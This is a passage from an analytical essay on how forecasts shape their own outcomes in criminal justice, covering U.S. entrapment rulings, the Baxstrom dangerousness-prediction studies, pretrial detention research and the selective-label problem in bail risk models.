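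By March 1987 the government had been sending him letters for 26 months and still had no evidence that he had ever intentionally possessed illegal images. The Customs Service then sent him a brochure for such images under the name of a Canadian company. He placed an order, which never arrived. The Postal Service, posing as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", sent him a letter opposing censorship and later a catalogue. He ordered a magazine from the catalogue, and agents arrested him after delivering a copy. In his house they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

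A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Entrapment is a defence for people whom the government induced to commit a crime they were not predisposed to commit. The Court held that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jacobson was disposed to commit this crime before any agent approached him. It accepted that he was predisposed by May 1987, but found that the prosecution had not shown that this predisposition was independent of the government's attention to him since January 1985.

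The only earlier evidence was the 1984 order, which was legal. The Court reasoned that most people obey laws even when they disapprove of them, so a man who buys something while it is lawful may well stop when it becomes a crime. His answers to the questionnaires showed what he liked, but not that he would break the law to get it.

### Why the disposition had to be his own

Without this rule, agents could create the disposition they had predicted and then present it to the jury as proof that they were right. They would be like Merton's prophet, who cites the bank's failure as proof that the rumour was true.

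The Court's official reason for the defence is based on what Congress intended. Sykes (2014), in the federal appeals court opinion *United States v. Mayfield*, traces this reason to a Prohibition case of 1932. An undercover agent had repeatedly begged a fellow veteran of the First World War for whiskey until he fetched some. The Court decided that Congress could not have meant its criminal laws to cover otherwise innocent people whom officials had lured into crime. Sykes remarks that some might call this theory implausible. Other justices, beginning with Louis Brandeis in 1928, wanted courts to throw out such cases to protect the courts' own integrity. Under their test, a court would judge whether the conduct of the police was likely to catch only people who were ready to offend. The court would not have to work out what Jacobson himself would have done, but it would still have to judge how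 people in general respond to such letters.

Sykes also gives the more practical reason that a sting reduces crime when it catches someone who would have offended anyway, but otherwise only produces a crime to prosecute.

Persuasion changes what an arrest proves. Suppose agents have a mailing list of 1,000 people, 50 of whom would buy illegal images without government encouragement.

| What the agents do | Buyers among the 50 | Buyers among the other 950 | Share of buyers who would have bought anyway |
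|---|---|---|---|
| Make one plain offer | 45 | 19 | 45 of 64, or about 70% |
| Persuade people for two years, then make the offer | 48 | 285 | 48 of 333, or about 14% |

The long campaign leads to five times as many arrests, but only three of the additional arrests are of people the agents were looking for. The other 266 are of people who would have left the material alone.

The plain offer isn't conclusive either, since 70% is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the Court said that if the agents had simply offered Jacobson the material and he had promptly ordered it, he probably would not have been entitled to have the jury consider entrapment. That is reasonable if hardly anyone accepts such an offer unless they were going to offend anyway. The opinion gives no figures on this, and they presumably differ from crime to crime.

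In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that Jacobson had only two chances to buy illegal images, took both, and each time said he might order more. Nobody had threatened him or played on his sympathy, and he could have thrown the letters away. In her view, the question was whether he was predisposed when an agent first suggested a crime, and the earlier letters had not suggested one. She worried that under the majority's rule a man who took a bribe could claim that learning the amount offered had made him want it.

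O'Connor makes a strong case that Jacobson was willing by 1987, but the majority agreed with that. Her starting point would have let agents spend years changing a person's attitudes, as long as they did not mention a crime until the end. The majority's rule, however, sets no clear limit on how long agents can do this. Under it, 26 months of letters about censorship was too much, but it is unclear whether three months would have been.

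### Willing, but in no position to offend

Jacobson needed only a catalogue and a stamp to place his order. Some crimes also take skill or contacts, so a person can be willing to commit them and never get the chance. In *United States v. Hollingsworth*, Posner (1994) decided that a person's ability to commit the crime matters as well as their willingness.

William Pickard, an orthodontist in Arkansas, and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer, had set themselves up as international bankers, but they had no experience and attracted no customers. In May 1990 Pickard advertised an unused Grenadian banking licence in *USA Today* for $29,950. A customs agent attending a seminar on money laundering that day saw the advertisement and assumed that anyone selling a foreign bank might be interested in laundering. Posner found this odd, because a launderer would presumably want to keep the licence. The agent,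 calling himself Tom Hinch, was the only person who replied. Their talks lapsed for more than five months, until he came back with cash he said came from smuggling guns. In return for fees, the two men took $200,000 of it in instalments and had the same amount wired to his account.

A jury convicted them both. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered their acquittal by six votes to five. Posner wrote for the majority that a predisposed person must be both willing and in a position to commit the crime. His training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must make it likely that a real criminal would have drawn him into it if the government had not. Posner gave the example of a man who would happily counterfeit money but has no idea how. Such a man is not predisposed, even if he commits the crime once agents have bought him a printer, hired him a staff and left him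 only a button to press. Posner called Pickard "objectively harmless" for the same reason, since no real smuggler would have trusted him with money.

In Posner's view, lacking some piece of equipment does not by itself mean that a person was entrapped. If a man has planned to smuggle arms to Cuba and needs only a boat, an agent can tell him where to buy one without entrapping him, because somebody else could easily have told him.

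The dissenters doubted that Pickard was so harmless. Judge Coffey noted that Pickard himself brought up buying cashier's checks and money orders with the cash, patted the agent down for a recording device, and was carrying a false passport when the agents arrested him. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, replies that this evidence proves only that Pickard was willing and does not suggest that a criminal would have hired him.

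Judge Easterbrook objected that the Supreme Court had said nothing in *Jacobson* about whether a defendant was in a position to commit the crime without the government's help, and that lower courts should follow what the Court wrote. This is a serious problem for Posner's test. Even McAdams, who defends the test, finds it hard to read *Jacobson* as permitting it. Jacobson would probably have lost if he had accepted a first offer, although accepting sooner would not have made him any better able to find illegal images on his own. Posner relied on the Court's closing remark about a law-abiding citizen who, "left to his own devices", would probably never have offended, which can describe someone who is unable to offend as well as someone who is unwilling.

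Easterbrook also argued that the police mostly catch bumblers, and that plenty of people no cleverer than Pickard break the currency laws without government help. He added that the start of a criminal career is often the best time to stop it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected Posner's test in 1997, reasoning that nobody is in a position to bribe an official unless the official cooperates. McAdams answers that Posner would have convicted Pickard if Pickard had had the right knowledge or contacts, and would not have required the government to name a criminal who would have used him.

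McAdams argues that the risk of someone offending depends on both preferences and opportunities. Other scholars had proposed that agents should never offer more than the going price for a crime, because nearly everyone has a price. Katz illustrates their point with the story of Arthur MacArthur, an army captain in New Orleans and the father of General Douglas MacArthur, who was offered a large bribe. He sent the money to the Treasury and asked for a transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." An agent who tempted such a man with ten times the usual bribe would learn nothing about how he would respond to a real one. McAdams adds that courts should also ask whether this particular person could have got the going price. A landlord who wants to burn down a building for the insurance won't pay an amateur, because a clumsy fire would send the landlord to prison.

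McAdams seems right that a lack of opportunity counts as much as a lack of desire if the question is whether someone would have offended. But the result is hard to defend as a judgment of blame, since Pickard was as willing as a competent launderer and was acquitted because he was incompetent. Posner accepted this because he thought the criminal law should prevent harm rather than judge people's characters. He also noted that there is no defence of private entrapment. If a real dealer had written to Jacobson for 26 months, Jacobson would have been guilty, however unlikely he was to have bought anything without the letters.

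### Entrapment since 1994

Few other courts have settled whether position matters. A panel of the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans followed Posner and acquitted a man of money laundering, but the full court withdrew that ruling in 1998. Preis, in *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers*, counts this as a rejection of the test, but the Fifth Circuit said it could not address the question because the defendant had never raised it. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, in a section called *Recent Entrapment Cases*, lists *Jacobson* as the Supreme Court's latest case on the defence, so the appeals courts have had to work out the details themselves.

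The Seventh Circuit returned to the subject in *Mayfield*. Leslie Mayfield had served a long sentence for crimes that included an armed carjacking, and said he was trying to stay out of crime. A co-worker, who was a paid informant, kept inviting him to rob a drug gang's stash house. Mayfield said he refused for weeks. After an accident damaged his car, the informant gave him $180 for the repairs and later hinted that a street gang might punish him if he did not repay it. Mayfield agreed to the robbery, recruited a crew and turned up armed. The trial judge did not let him argue entrapment, and he received 322 months in prison.

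The full court ordered a new trial. Sykes wrote that predisposition is "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological". A person is predisposed if he was ready and willing to commit the crime and probably would have done so without the government, or if he actively wanted to but had not yet found the means. Mayfield's record was relevant but not conclusive. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had refused to treat drug convictions five and nine years old as proof that a recovering addict was ready to sell drugs. Sykes also wrote that to induce a crime, agents must do more than ask someone to commit it. They must also do something, such as pestering, threatening or appealing to friendship, that creates a risk that someone who otherwise wouldn't commit the crime will do so.

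Easterbrook dissented again, arguing that only someone already disposed to violence would have agreed to a plan that involved fighting three armed guards. That inference is reasonable if Mayfield agreed for the money, but much weaker if he agreed because he was afraid of a gang, and no jury had considered whether fear was his reason.

Later rulings have also favoured letting juries decide. In a February 2020 FBI sting, an agent posing as a girl called Bailey pressed a man named Anderson to meet her. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge weighed the evidence on entrapment and barred the defence. Ankney's *Seventh Circuit* reports that the appeals court disagreed, because there was some evidence both that the government had induced Anderson and that he was not predisposed. Bacharach (2025) considered a similar question for the Tenth Circuit in *United States v. Spradley*. Casemine's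 *The Low-Threshold Rule for Entrapment Instructions* reports that the court held that a jury must hear the defence whenever the evidence could reasonably support both elements. It also reports that the court warned prosecutors not to rely too heavily on having given the target a chance to back out.

Under the Ninth Circuit's *5.2 Entrapment*, a model jury instruction last updated in July 2026, a judge may tell jurors that giving in to the hope of illegal profit is not entrapment by itself, although they may consider everything the officers did to persuade the defendant.

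### Taking away the arrest, or taking away the letters

A court judges what John would have done by imagining that the detectives did not interrupt him, and what Jacobson would have done by imagining that the agents never approached him. Both judgments are baseline forecasts, but they differ in how much the court has to imagine.

| | John | Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities did | Stopped the crime | Proposed the crime |
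| What the court imagines away | The arrest | Every approach by an agent |
| Where the imagined story begins | Near Joan's house, with John holding a gun | In January 1985, before the first letter |
| Who has to prove what | John must show that he probably gave up voluntarily | The prosecution must show, beyond reasonable doubt, that he was already disposed to offend |

In John's case the court has to work out only what he would have done in the next few minutes, and it knows his plan, his weapon and his victim. It cannot find out whether he would have turned back at the last moment, because the arrest took away his chance to do so. If the detectives had waited for him to reach the door, they would have had better evidence, but Joan would have been in more danger. Their timing also affects the renunciation defence, since a man they arrest early has had less time to change his mind.

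Whether Jacobson "would have" offended without the sting depends on how many years the court considers, and there is no obvious cutoff. If he had a 2% chance each year of buying illegal images from a real seller, his chance of doing so at least once in thirty years would be about 45%. Posner accepted that the government might have proved that Pickard would have turned to laundering "sooner or later", while Sykes quoted a definition of a predisposed person as someone who is "presently ready and willing". Posner's test also requires a guess about whether someone else would have offered the temptation that the agents did.

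Jacobson's acquittal therefore leaves open whether he was a false positive. The government could not prove that he wasn't, partly because its own letters had spoiled the evidence. The inspectors had his name for about eight months before they first wrote to him. If they had found in that time that real sellers were sending him illegal images, their letters could not have produced that evidence.

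## Detained as dangerous, then released: the Baxstrom patients

Psychiatrists who confine a patient because he might attack someone have the same problem as the police who detain Ruben, since a peaceful year in custody doesn't show whether the person needed to be there. A mistaken release is much easier to see. Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, describes a man in Albany, New York, whom a judge reluctantly released on condition that he continue psychiatric care. Within a month, police arrested him for stabbing another man to death. After this and three other cases, the local newspaper questioned whether the state's psychiatrists were fit for their jobs. The newspaper could not have reported on a patient who spent ten years in hospital but would have harmed nobody, because no one could have identified him.

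Doctors mostly release the patients they consider safe, so ordinary releases provide little evidence about the patients they consider dangerous. Testing a forecast that a patient will be violent requires releasing the patient anyway. In 1966 a court ruling led New York to do something close to this.

### A ruling about hearings

Johnnie Baxstrom was in a New York prison for assault when a prison doctor certified him insane in 1961. The authorities moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the state's prison department. His sentence ended that December, but he stayed at Dannemora because officials in the mental health department had decided, before he had any hearing, that he was unsuitable for an ordinary, or "civil", mental hospital. At the hearing, where Baxstrom had no lawyer, Dannemora's assistant director said he had no objection to a transfer. The judge hoped Baxstrom would be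 transferred but had no power to order it.

He was still there when the U.S. Supreme Court held, in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), that New York had denied him the equal protection of the laws. Other people whom the state committed to hospital could ask a jury to review whether they were mentally ill, and the state could not send them to a prison-department hospital unless a court had found them dangerous. The justices ruled that Baxstrom had a right to the same hearings as everyone else, but did not decide whether he was dangerous.

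A month later, New York began moving 967 patients, including Baxstrom, from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil ones, although nobody had changed their mind about how dangerous the patients were. A jury soon found that Baxstrom did not need to stay in hospital. He left in May 1966 and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

### What the patients did

The civil hospitals expected trouble. According to Rappeport, in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*, they set up secure wards and offered their staff judo training. Steadman, a sociologist, and his colleague Joseph Cocozza later analysed the records of 246 patients, including all 47 women and a random sample of the men, over about four years.

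Steadman reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that half of the patients were still in civil hospitals in October 1970, a third were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 26 of the 967 had ever gone back to a secure hospital. The 121 people in the sample who spent time in the community had been out for more than two years on average. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences. Only three of the convictions were for felonies, one of them a robbery.

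About 20% of the patients had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. If keeping them in secure hospitals amounted to a forecast that each would be violent elsewhere, that forecast was right for about 193 of the 967 and wrong for about 774, or four false positives for every correct forecast. If the forecast was that they would be too violent for a civil hospital to manage, then judged by returns to secure care, it was wrong for 941 people, or 97%.

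It isn't clear, though, that anyone had made either forecast. Officials may only have thought that the risk was too high. If they had put each patient's risk of assault at one in five, they would have been right about the group, even though most of its members attacked nobody. The judo lessons suggest that hospital staff expected much worse, but it is hard to measure how accurate an expectation like that was. Researchers can't determine from a follow-up study whether a one-in-five risk justifies locking someone up.

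Steadman also compared these patients with 359 others, whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the previous two years.

| | Transferred after the ruling | Transferred earlier with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the men at transfer | 48 | 58 |
| Had a recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Released into the community | 49% | 36% |
| Arrested, among those released | 17% | 12% |

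The patients whom psychiatrists had held back were about three times as likely as the approved patients to have a recorded assault, so the psychiatrists may have had some ability to tell who was more dangerous. But the approved patients were ten years older on average and died at a much higher rate, which left them less time and perhaps less strength to attack anyone. A rule based on age alone might have predicted assaults as well as the psychiatrists did.

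Pennsylvania and Massachusetts made similar transfers. *The criminally insane*, by Thornberry and Jacoby, followed the Pennsylvania patients. *A Base Expectancy Model for Forensic Release Decisions* (Cohen, McEwen and colleagues, 1986) gives their rearrest rate as 24%, and the rate in a Massachusetts study as 14% within 14 months. These figures cover arrests for any offense, so most patients in each group were not rearrested at all. By comparison, the arrest rate was 41% among ordinary psychiatric patients with two or more prior arrests who left New York's state hospitals in 1975.

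### Why rare violence produces false positives

Even a good test would produce many false positives, because most people in these groups will not be violent. The share who will be violent is called the base rate. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients, and the test correctly identifies 90% of those who will be violent and 90% of those who won't.

| Patients who will be violent | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged patients who are false positives |
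|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30 (3%) | 27 | 97 | 78% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. The 20% row matches the share of Baxstrom patients with any recorded assault, and the 3% row is close to the share who returned to secure hospitals. More serious violence is rarer, so a larger share of the people the test flags for it are flagged wrongly.

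*Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (Monahan, 1981) quotes the advice that when the base rate is 10% and the evidence is unreliable, a forecast should stay very close to 10%. Among 1,000 patients, a test that is right only 60% of the time in each direction would flag 60 of the 100 violent patients and 360 of the other 900, so a flagged patient's risk would be 60 in 420, or about 14%. The forensic psychiatrist Mossman argued in 2000 that even reasonably accurate instruments may have little practical value for clinicians who make decisions about violent patients. The middle row of the table gives one possible reason, which is that a clinician who detains everyone flagged by a 90% accurate test will be wrong about half of them.

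Steadman scored each Baxstrom patient's criminal history from 0 to 15, using juvenile record, earlier imprisonment, violent convictions and the seriousness of the latest offence. The researchers then combined this score with age and tested the combination on 98 patients who had been out in the community, 14 of whom had been violent there.

| | Violent after release | Not violent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 |
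| Everyone else | 3 | 59 |

Detaining the 36 people in the top row would have prevented 11 of the 14 cases of violence, but it would also have meant holding 25 people who harmed nobody. The rule makes 28 mistakes (25 false positives and three violent patients missed), while predicting that nobody would be violent makes 14. By that count, ignoring the rule is better, but only because the count treats an unnecessary detention as being as bad as an assault. The rule would probably do worse on new patients, because the researchers chose the cutoffs to fit these ones.

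Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, accept a similar trade-off, arguing that officials may take forecasts into account even if they would have to detain three high-risk people to be sure of preventing one violent crime. Here the ratio is 36 to 11, or slightly more than three to one. But Miller and Morris add that officials must never use a forecast to punish someone more than they would otherwise deserve. Baxstrom had already served his sentence, so their argument could not justify punishing him for longer. The state would have to defend his detention as treatment or protection, even though it might have felt the same to him as punishment.

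In *Purblind Justice*, Moore explains why critics find such errors especially troubling in criminal justice. Extra punishment for someone wrongly predicted to be dangerous is "doubly undeserved", because it is not for a past act and the forecast is wrong. Moore also points out that forecasts can justify leniency. The rule above is more convincing when officials use it to justify leniency, since 59 of the 62 people in the bottom row were not violent after release.

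### Putting the psychiatrists to the test

The transfers tested a blanket decision about hundreds of people, so they are weak evidence of how well a psychiatrist can judge one patient after a careful examination. In Massachusetts, a team led by Harry Kozol assessed patients more thoroughly, most of them men convicted of sex offences. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man and checked his account against those of relatives, teachers and employers. Of the 386 patients the team recommended for release, 8% later committed a violent offence. Courts also released 49 men whom the team considered dangerous, and about 35% of those men later committed a violent offence.

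Kozol's team concluded that dangerousness could be reliably diagnosed. Steadman objected that some of the 386 had been free for less than a year, while some of the 49 had been free for up to two years. That difference probably can't explain all of the fourfold gap, but nobody could tell how long most of the other men had been free. Even if the gap was real, nearly two of every three men the team considered dangerous committed no known violent offence. This was still among the better results of the period. Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which between 54% and 99.7% of the people forecast to be violent were not.

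Steadman and Cocozza then ran their own test. From 1971, New York required psychiatrists to tell the court whether defendants who were unfit to stand trial were dangerous. The law defined a dangerous person as someone so mentally ill that his presence was "dangerous to the safety" of others. This gave psychiatrists little guidance. All of these defendants first went to secure hospitals, whatever the psychiatrists had said, which made it fairer to compare those judged dangerous with those judged not dangerous. Over three years, police arrested 13 of the 96 released "dangerous" defendants for a violent crime (14%) and 11 of the 70 released "non-dangerous" ones (16%).

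So the two groups did not differ at all on the outcome that mattered most. In hospital the "dangerous" group was slightly more assaultive (42% against 36% during the first stay), but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also too small to rule out that the forecasts had modest skill.

The psychiatrists' predictions may have gone wrong because they relied on poor evidence. Of 149 reports that gave reasons for finding a defendant dangerous, 83 mentioned delusional or impaired thinking, the most common reason. Only 15 mentioned earlier crimes, although criminal history was one of two factors that had helped identify the violent Baxstrom patients. Monahan, reviewing the research of the time, found that mental illness did not seem to be linked to violence in people who had not been violent before. The review also describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted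 students' grades less accurately with 22 facts about each student than with four, yet felt more confident.

### What the releases cannot show

The Baxstrom patients had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals and were middle-aged when they left. The 26 who later went back were younger, averaging 33. Steadman warned that the patients were not typical of people then entering hospital through the courts, one group of whom had an average age of 30. A forecast that a 30-year-old man will be violent may be right even if he is harmless at 47.

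Rappeport, a psychiatrist, defended his colleagues mainly by arguing that the patients had once been dangerous and the forecasts had gone out of date. If the hospitals had held them for four years instead of fourteen, he argued, the forecasts might have looked more realistic. This may well be true, but it excuses only the early years of detention. Keeping a man in a secure hospital in 1965 required a forecast about 1965, and while he stayed there, nothing happened that would have shown anyone that the old forecast no longer held.

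Rappeport also suggested that the forecasts might have made the patients less dangerous. He thought that people who have had long, unpleasant stays in an institution control themselves to avoid being sent back. He also proposed, while admitting it was a guess, that when professionals call a patient ill or dangerous, the patient gains an explanation for his behaviour and begins to see how he appears to others. If so, the forecasts were partly self-defeating, and some of the 774 apparent false positives would have been violent if they had never been detained or labelled. But ageing would explain the same figures, and a label can also do harm, as it did in Merton's examples.

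The patients were also transferred to civil hospitals, not released outright, and half were still in hospital at the end. Their wards had prepared for violence, and those preparations may have prevented some of it. The 20% figure therefore covers what these people did in civil hospitals and, for some of them, afterwards. It does not show what all 967 would have done if the state had simply released them. Those who reached the community were not a random half either, since patients were more likely to be released if someone outside took an interest in them. The figure also includes only recorded assaults.

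We also can't learn much from the releases about forecasts for the next few days. Miller and Morris say that short-term predictions in a crisis are much more reliable than long-term ones. Monahan gives the hypothetical case of a Mr Smith, who has chased his foreman with a crowbar and has two earlier arrests for assault. In hospital, he says he still wants to get even. The examining clinician tells the judge that Smith will more likely than not seriously injure someone, probably the foreman, within two weeks. That is far more specific than anything officials had said about Baxstrom, and Smith's threats make it easier to believe. But the hospital wants to keep him for another 14 days, and if the judge agrees, he will spend the whole forecast period on a ward.

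## Held before trial on a forecast of crime

New York transferred all the Baxstrom patients, so no similar group stayed in the secure hospitals for comparison. Bail courts unintentionally create a comparison group when they release some defendants and hold similar ones.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The hearing often lasts only a few minutes. The judge has to estimate whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. The judge can then release him on a promise, impose conditions, set money bail or refuse bail. A defendant who can't raise the money stays in jail. No court has convicted him yet, so the official reason for holding him is something he might do. If the judge fears a new crime, jailing him can prevent it, which makes the forecast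 self-defeating, but can also make him more likely to commit a crime after he gets out, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

A simple comparison of held and released defendants can't show this, because judges try to hold the riskier ones. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using differences between bail judges in about 421,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. In Philadelphia, six bail judges rotate through eight-hour shifts, and in Miami-Dade, about sixty judges take turns at the weekend hearings. Some judges are much stricter than others, and defendants get one nearly at random.

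Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and a lenient judge releases 60 of 100 similar ones. If police later arrest two more of the lenient judge's defendants, the ten extra releases must explain the two extra arrests:

effect of release = difference in arrests ÷ difference in releases = 2 ÷ 10 = 20 percentage points

This figure applies only to defendants whom some judges would release and others would hold. These defendants made up about 13% of the sample. Every judge would have released another 51%, and no judge would have released the remaining 36%, at least not at first.

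The method requires that the bail judge affects defendants only by releasing or holding them. That is plausible here, because the courts assign trial judges separately. It also requires that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. This assumption could fail if, for example, one judge is lenient on drug charges but strict on assault. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, used the same method in Philadelphia and argued that such failures were large enough to matter there. Dobbie and colleagues found no systematic sign of them.

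### Fewer arrests before the case ends, more afterwards

The table gives the effect of holding a marginal defendant for at least three days after the hearing. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest before the case ends | −18.9 | −27 to −11 |
| New arrest after the case ends | +12.1 | +1 to +23 |
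| Any new arrest within two years | −1.5 | −14 to +11 |
| Found guilty | +14.0 | +6 to +22 |
| In formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 | −21 to +2 |

A forecast that a marginal defendant will be arrested again therefore tends to be self-defeating until his case ends and self-fulfilling afterwards. The two effects don't add up to the two-year figure because police arrest some people in both periods.

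Part of this pattern could be an artefact of how long cases last. Released defendants wait about 41 days longer for their cases to end, so they have more time to be arrested before that point and less time after it. But Dobbie and colleagues got similar results when they split everyone's two years at the same point, the median length of a case.

The estimated effect over two years is near zero, but the range includes both a large fall and a large rise in arrests, so the study doesn't show whether detention reduces crime overall. It does suggest that a court will overestimate the benefit of detention if it counts only the arrests prevented before trial.

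Detention may lead to later arrests by keeping people out of work. Three to four years after the hearing, released defendants were more likely than detained ones to be employed, and the entire difference came from people who had a job and no conviction. This suggests that employers were turning away people with convictions. However, the employment estimate is imprecise, and the study doesn't prove that being out of work caused the later arrests. Closer police attention to people with convictions could also explain some of them.

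Judges' forecasts can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The ACLU's *Index of Exhibits* (2019), part of a federal lawsuit over bail, includes a study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang that compares judges in the same two cities. If judges held everyone to the same standard, white and Black defendants at the margin, whose release was a close call, would be equally likely to offend before trial. The chance of a new arrest was about 22 percentage points higher for the white defendants, which means judges released white people at levels of risk that led them to detain Black people. Both Black and white judges did this, and inexperienced judges did it more. The study concludes that the most likely cause was stereotypes that exaggerated how dangerous Black defendants were. As with Merton's strikebreakers, the arrests that detention causes can then seem to confirm the stereotype.

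### The same bail, but not the same money

Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied 380,689 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Misdemeanours are the less serious class of crime. The county usually set bail from a schedule. Bail started at $500 for a minor charge with no criminal record, and rose in steps of $500 to a maximum of $5,000, depending on the seriousness of the charge and the number of earlier convictions. More than half of the defendants failed to post bail within a week.

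The study compared defendants who had the same bail, similar charges and similar records, but only one of whom was released, rather than comparing judges. To the extent that the bail amount reflected a forecast, both defendants had the same one, and the main difference between them was often who could pay. This comes close to observing Ruben under two policies, though with two different people.

People who can raise $1,000 may also have steadier jobs and more helpful families, which weakens the comparison. Courts convicted the detained defendants about 24 percentage points more often than the released ones. The gap shrank to 14 points once the researchers controlled for everything they could measure, and unmeasured differences might explain some of the rest.

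They therefore added a second comparison, based on the day of the hearing. Someone who needs a friend to bring cash has a better chance of getting out if the weekend is near, because the friend is more likely to be off work and to have just been paid. According to the ACLU exhibits, 40.6% of defendants with a Tuesday hearing got out, compared with 44.2% of those with a Thursday hearing, although the average bail was $2,297 on both days. The results were very similar to those of the first comparison.

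Detention reduced crime at first, but by eighteen months after the hearing it had led to about 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, the effect was roughly zero. One likely reason for the difference is that misdemeanour cases are short, so detention has little time to prevent crime, while a few days in jail can be enough for someone to lose a job or a home.

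Later evidence partly supports this. In 2017, litigation led Harris County to start releasing many more misdemeanour defendants. Heaton (2022), in *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform*, used the sudden change as a natural experiment and found that new prosecutions fell by 6%. Prosecutions also depend on what police and prosecutors choose to pursue, so they are not a direct count of crimes. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures reports that police chiefs and sheriffs, including the sheriff of Harris County, had told the court that unnecessary detention leads to more crime.

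Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, but new arrests before trial rose by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The 0.7 figure averages over everyone in the programme, including many who would have been released anyway, so it isn't directly comparable with the 18.9 points for marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. The result still suggests that holding people on minor charges prevents little crime in the short run.

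### Detention also produces guilty pleas

Detention also makes defendants more likely to be convicted of the original charge. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, it raised the chance of a guilty plea by about 11 percentage points, which accounts for most of the rise in convictions. Stevenson found that detention made conviction 13% more likely, mostly because defendants pleaded guilty when they would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

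Heaton and colleagues explain that prosecutors routinely offer people in jail on misdemeanour charges a sentence of probation or "time served", the days already spent there. Defendants who plead guilty can go home, while those who insist they are innocent may have to wait in jail for a trial.

Detention raised the chance of conviction most for defendants who had the most reason to fight the charge. The increase was 20 percentage points for people with no earlier charges in the county, but only 9 points for people who had some. It was 3 points in drink-driving cases, where an alcohol test usually decides the case, and 22 points in assault cases, which often depend on witnesses.

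These figures can't show how many of the extra convictions were of innocent people, since some guilty defendants who are released will escape conviction because a witness loses interest. Whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, anyone who takes the conviction as proof that the judge was right to detain him is relying partly on an effect of the detention.

The conviction then becomes evidence for the next forecast. Suppose an innocent man with no record can't raise $500 bail and pleads guilty to get out of jail. If police arrest him again on a similar charge, the Harris County schedule can set his bail at $1,000, which he is even less likely to have. Fybish and Susnjak call this a feature feedback loop, because the decision changes one of the facts the model uses for its next prediction.

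### What a risk model learns from bail records

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes each defendant as having two possible outcomes, one if the court releases him and one if it detains him. The record can contain only one. A model that learns from these records may therefore learn the wrong risk, even if every entry is correct.

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants facing burglary charges, sixty have a stable home and a 20% chance of a new arrest if released. The other forty have nowhere to live and a 60% chance of a new arrest if released. Judges ask about housing at the hearing, release the sixty and hold the forty, but nobody enters the answers in the database.

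| How the designers treat the detained defendants | Forecast for a burglary defendant |
|---|---|
| Leave them out of the data | 12 of 60, or 20% |
| Count them as people who were not arrested | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Know what they would have done if released | 36 of 100, or 36% |

Only the last figure is a baseline forecast, and the court's records don't contain it. The better the judges were at picking out the dangerous defendants, the lower the model's forecast for burglary defendants will be. If the court then relies on the 20% forecast and releases all 100, it should expect 36 arrests instead of 20. Lenders have the same problem, since they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan.

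The gap can also make a model look biased, or hide a bias it has. Suppose a model flags 100 men and 100 women, and 40 in each group would be arrested if released. The court detains all the flagged men but only half of the flagged women, chosen at random. Because the men are detained, none will be arrested, while about 20 of the women will be. The model will seem to have been wrong about every man it flagged, although it was equally accurate for both groups. Mishler and Dalmasso show more generally that a model can meet a fairness standard on old data and fail it once decision-makers act on its forecasts, even if the people being assessed haven't changed.

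### Accurate because it did harm

Checking a model's accuracy after a year or two of use may not reveal to a court that the model is bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypothetical example from medicine to show why. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects, so it builds a model of survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner than before, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than it used to.

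The paper measures accuracy by the AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

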